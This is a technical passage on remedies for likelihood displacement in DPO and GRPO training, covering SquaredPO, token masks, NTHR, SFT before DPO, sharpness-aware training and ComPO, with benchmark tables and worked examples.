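A second condition, needed to avoid displacement, is that f has its minimum at 1 or above. The same loss also follows from a flawed objective that penalizes only the responses in the dataset. Under that objective, moving a pair's ratios toward the minimum of f reduces the penalty, and the freed probability can go to responses outside the dataset without penalty. Suppose the minimum is at c, where c is at most 1. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best solution gives each response in the pair at most c times its reference probability. For KL, c is 1/e, so both responses can end up with 37% of their reference probability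 or less.

The paper proves that this condition is necessary but not that it is sufficient. Its own loss, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (ln t)²/2, which has its minimum at 1. The score for each response is then (ln t)/t. In the example with the halved probabilities, the SquaredPO loss at β = 0.1 is 0.614 for the original outcome and 0.468 for the halved one. The formula alone therefore favors the joint fall, which leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

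SquaredPO's loss flattens out early, which is probably what protects the preferred response. The experiments used β = 0.01. At that value, if the preferred response is at its reference probability and the rejected one has lost 6 log units, DPO's weight on the pair has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.485, whereas SquaredPO's gradient is practically zero.

The results fit this explanation. The next table adds SquaredPO to the TL;DR experiment described earlier, in which GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with those of the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

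| Passes over the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline but never improved much on the untrained model. Preferred responses still lost probability, but less than under DPO. Among the preferred responses whose probability fell during the first pass, 99.6% kept falling in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. In a smaller run with Qwen2-0.5B on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6% and 1.6%. After one pass, the two methods scored about the same on general chat benchmarks. The paper reports no test on unsafe requests.

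### Changing only some tokens

The remedies so far treat each response as a unit, but much of the interference comes from words that both responses share. If six shared words followed "positive" and "negative" in the earlier example, with the same probabilities as before, a token mask or token weight could change the pushes on those six words without changing the push on the word that differs.

| Pushes on the six shared words | Change in preferred | Change in rejected |
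|---|---|---|
| Both at full strength (DPO) | −0.16 | −2.64 |
| Downward push halved | +1.28 | −0.48 |
| Both removed | +0.80 | −1.20 |
| Downward push removed | +2.72 | +1.68 |

A sparse mask removes both pushes on most tokens. In this example, the mask gives the intended result and keeps the full contrast on the differing word. The two experiments on shared tokens described earlier suggest that weakening the downward push works better in practice than removing shared tokens. Neither experiment tested refusals of unsafe requests.

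Reinforcement learning provides a clearer test of token-level penalties. If a share s of the sampled answers is correct, GRPO pushes each correct answer up with weight √((1 − s)/s) and each wrong answer down with weight √(s/(1 − s)). With six correct answers out of eight, the weights are 0.58 and 1.73. GRPO therefore pushes each wrong answer to such an easy problem three times as hard as each correct one, and the wrong answer is often nearly right.

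*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* measured lazy likelihood displacement one update at a time, restarting from the same model for each problem. When the researchers removed the part of the update that lowers the probability of wrong answers, most of the correct answers that had gained little probability or lost some gained far more. The worst cases tended to have wrong answers that were almost correct. One problem asked for the number of odd primes below 30, and the wrong answer listed the primes and described the method correctly but then left out 29.

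The remedy is NTHR, the token score for GRPO mentioned earlier with CHES. Unlike CHES, it keeps the prediction-error coefficients. In the primes problem, it picked out words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection". In single-update tests, removing the penalty entirely from the tokens it picked out raised the probability of correct answers more than ordinary GRPO did, and more than removing the penalty from the same number of random tokens.

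The next table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks after full training on the MATH dataset.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9% | 36.3% |

The gains are consistent but rest on few problems. For the 3B model, the whole improvement came from the AIME and AMC competitions, where the model got about six more answers right, and accuracy fell on two of the three larger benchmarks. Removing all the downward pushes lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average to 39.8%, even though it usually raised the probability of correct answers the most. Models can evidently learn something useful from wrong answers, so a remedy shouldn't aim only to maximize the preferred response's probability. These experiments covered maths and didn't measure safety.

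### Changing the starting point

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, without changing DPO itself. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model beat one trained with the standard procedure in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

The squeezing account and gradient entanglement both predict that fine-tuning on the rejected response before DPO helps. In the squeezing account, fine-tuning makes the rejected response more likely, so DPO no longer pushes down an output that was already improbable. In the gradient entanglement account, it should also shorten the rejected gradient, which lowers the bottom edge of the disentanglement band and brings DPO's ratio of 1 closer to the band or inside it. The comparison therefore doesn't show which account is right. Making rejected responses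 more likely may not be enough to prevent displacement, because displacement still occurs in GRPO, which samples its wrong answers from the model itself.

The extra step is risky for safety data. If the rejected response complies with an unsafe request, the model first learns to comply, and DPO then has to undo that. The judges compared the answers' general quality, so they might have missed this problem.

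### Changing the optimizer

Sharpness-aware training computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, then applies it at the current point. A method presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026 applies this idea to DPO by perturbing the logits. The formulas for token gradients suggest why this could help. A perturbation that raises the DPO loss makes preferred tokens less likely and rejected ones more likely. For example, if it moves a preferred token from 0.60 to 0.55 and a rejected one, in a different context, from 0.30 to 0.35, the rejected token's gradient falls from 1.75 to 1.44 times the preferred token's, using the earlier measure of gradient size, 2(1 − p). The perturbation thus favors the preferred response, much as a larger weight would. It has no such effect at the first token where the responses diverge, because both tokens there have the same context.

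*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* stops using the preference loss on some pairs. Its method, ComPO, first runs DPO on pairs whose log-probabilities under the reference model differ by more than 3. For the remaining pairs, it makes 1,600 or more small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each one makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. ComPO then moves the weights in the average direction of the changes that do both, keeping only the largest entries (about 1% of the layer). It skips the step if fewer than 20% of the changes succeed.

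For small changes and a single pair, the successful directions average out to g⁺/‖g⁺‖ − g⁻/‖g⁻‖, before ComPO drops the small entries. Reward calibration without its smoothing follows the same direction. The two methods look different but aim at the same update. Its terms for the chosen and rejected responses have equal length, so a small step cannot lower the chosen response's probability or raise the rejected one's.

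The share of changes that succeed equals the angle between the two gradients divided by 360 degrees. For the near-duplicate in the table above, the angle is 2.7 degrees, so less than 1% of changes would succeed. The 20% threshold corresponds to an angle of 72 degrees, or a cosine similarity of 0.31, so ComPO would skip near-duplicates.

The pairs it did learn from were apparently not near-duplicates. For ten low-margin pairs, the paper reports between 242 and 591 successes on average. If each run used the usual 1,600 changes, the success rates were 15% to 37%, with a mean of 24%, close to what perpendicular gradients would give. A small gap in log-probability was therefore a poor sign of similar gradients. These rates are also hard to reconcile with the paper's convergence theorem, which assumes that the success check tracks one smooth objective, because about half of all small random changes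 would improve such an objective.

ComPO still improved chat quality on AlpacaEval 2. Compared with DPO on all UltraFeedback pairs, DPO on the higher-margin pairs followed by ComPO on 100 others raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 32.6% to 35.8% and Mistral-7B-Instruct's from 24.1% to 26.2%. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, Mistral's win rate fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. Even the largest probability changes in the paper's examples were small. In one run with Llama, the preferred response's log-probability rose from −46.761 to −46.728 and the rejected one's fell from −47.410 to −47.520. A later version also samples from the model during training to limit how far the model moves from the reference. It raised Gemma-3-4B's length-controlled win rate from 38.3% under DPO to 42.6%. Again, the paper doesn't report refusal rates.

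### Counterparts in contrastive learning

Some of these remedies would also make sense for a network that places images close to or far from an anchor, while others work only because a language model's probabilities must sum to one.

| Remedy | Nearest counterpart | Depends on probabilities summing to one |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal weights, as in DPO-Shift and ACPO | Triplet losses that weight the two pushes separately | No |
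| Reward calibration and ComPO | None in common use, but both would apply to coupled similarities | No |
| Token-level penalties | Corrections for false negatives | No |
| Added supervised term | Pulling the positive closer without negatives, which fails | Yes |
| A different divergence | None, since there is no reference distribution | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on both responses | None | Largely |

The ACPO paper says its method draws on contrastive losses with asymmetric margins. The closest precedent for changing the weights, though, is Xuan and colleagues' remedy for hard triplets. It shifts the weights the opposite way, because in their triplets the negative was the item moving in the wrong direction.

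Token-level penalties resemble the treatment of false negatives in contrastive learning, but they apply to parts of a response rather than whole examples. A wrong solution can be mostly right, and penalizing its correct steps is like using other photographs of dogs as negatives for a photograph of a dog. Unlike the debiased contrastive loss, NTHR tries to identify which negatives are false.

An image network trained to pull positives closer without negatives can collapse completely. The supervised term doesn't carry this risk in a language model, because raising the probability of one response necessarily takes probability from others. Every response outside the pair therefore acts as a weak negative for this term, including compliant answers that appear nowhere in the data.
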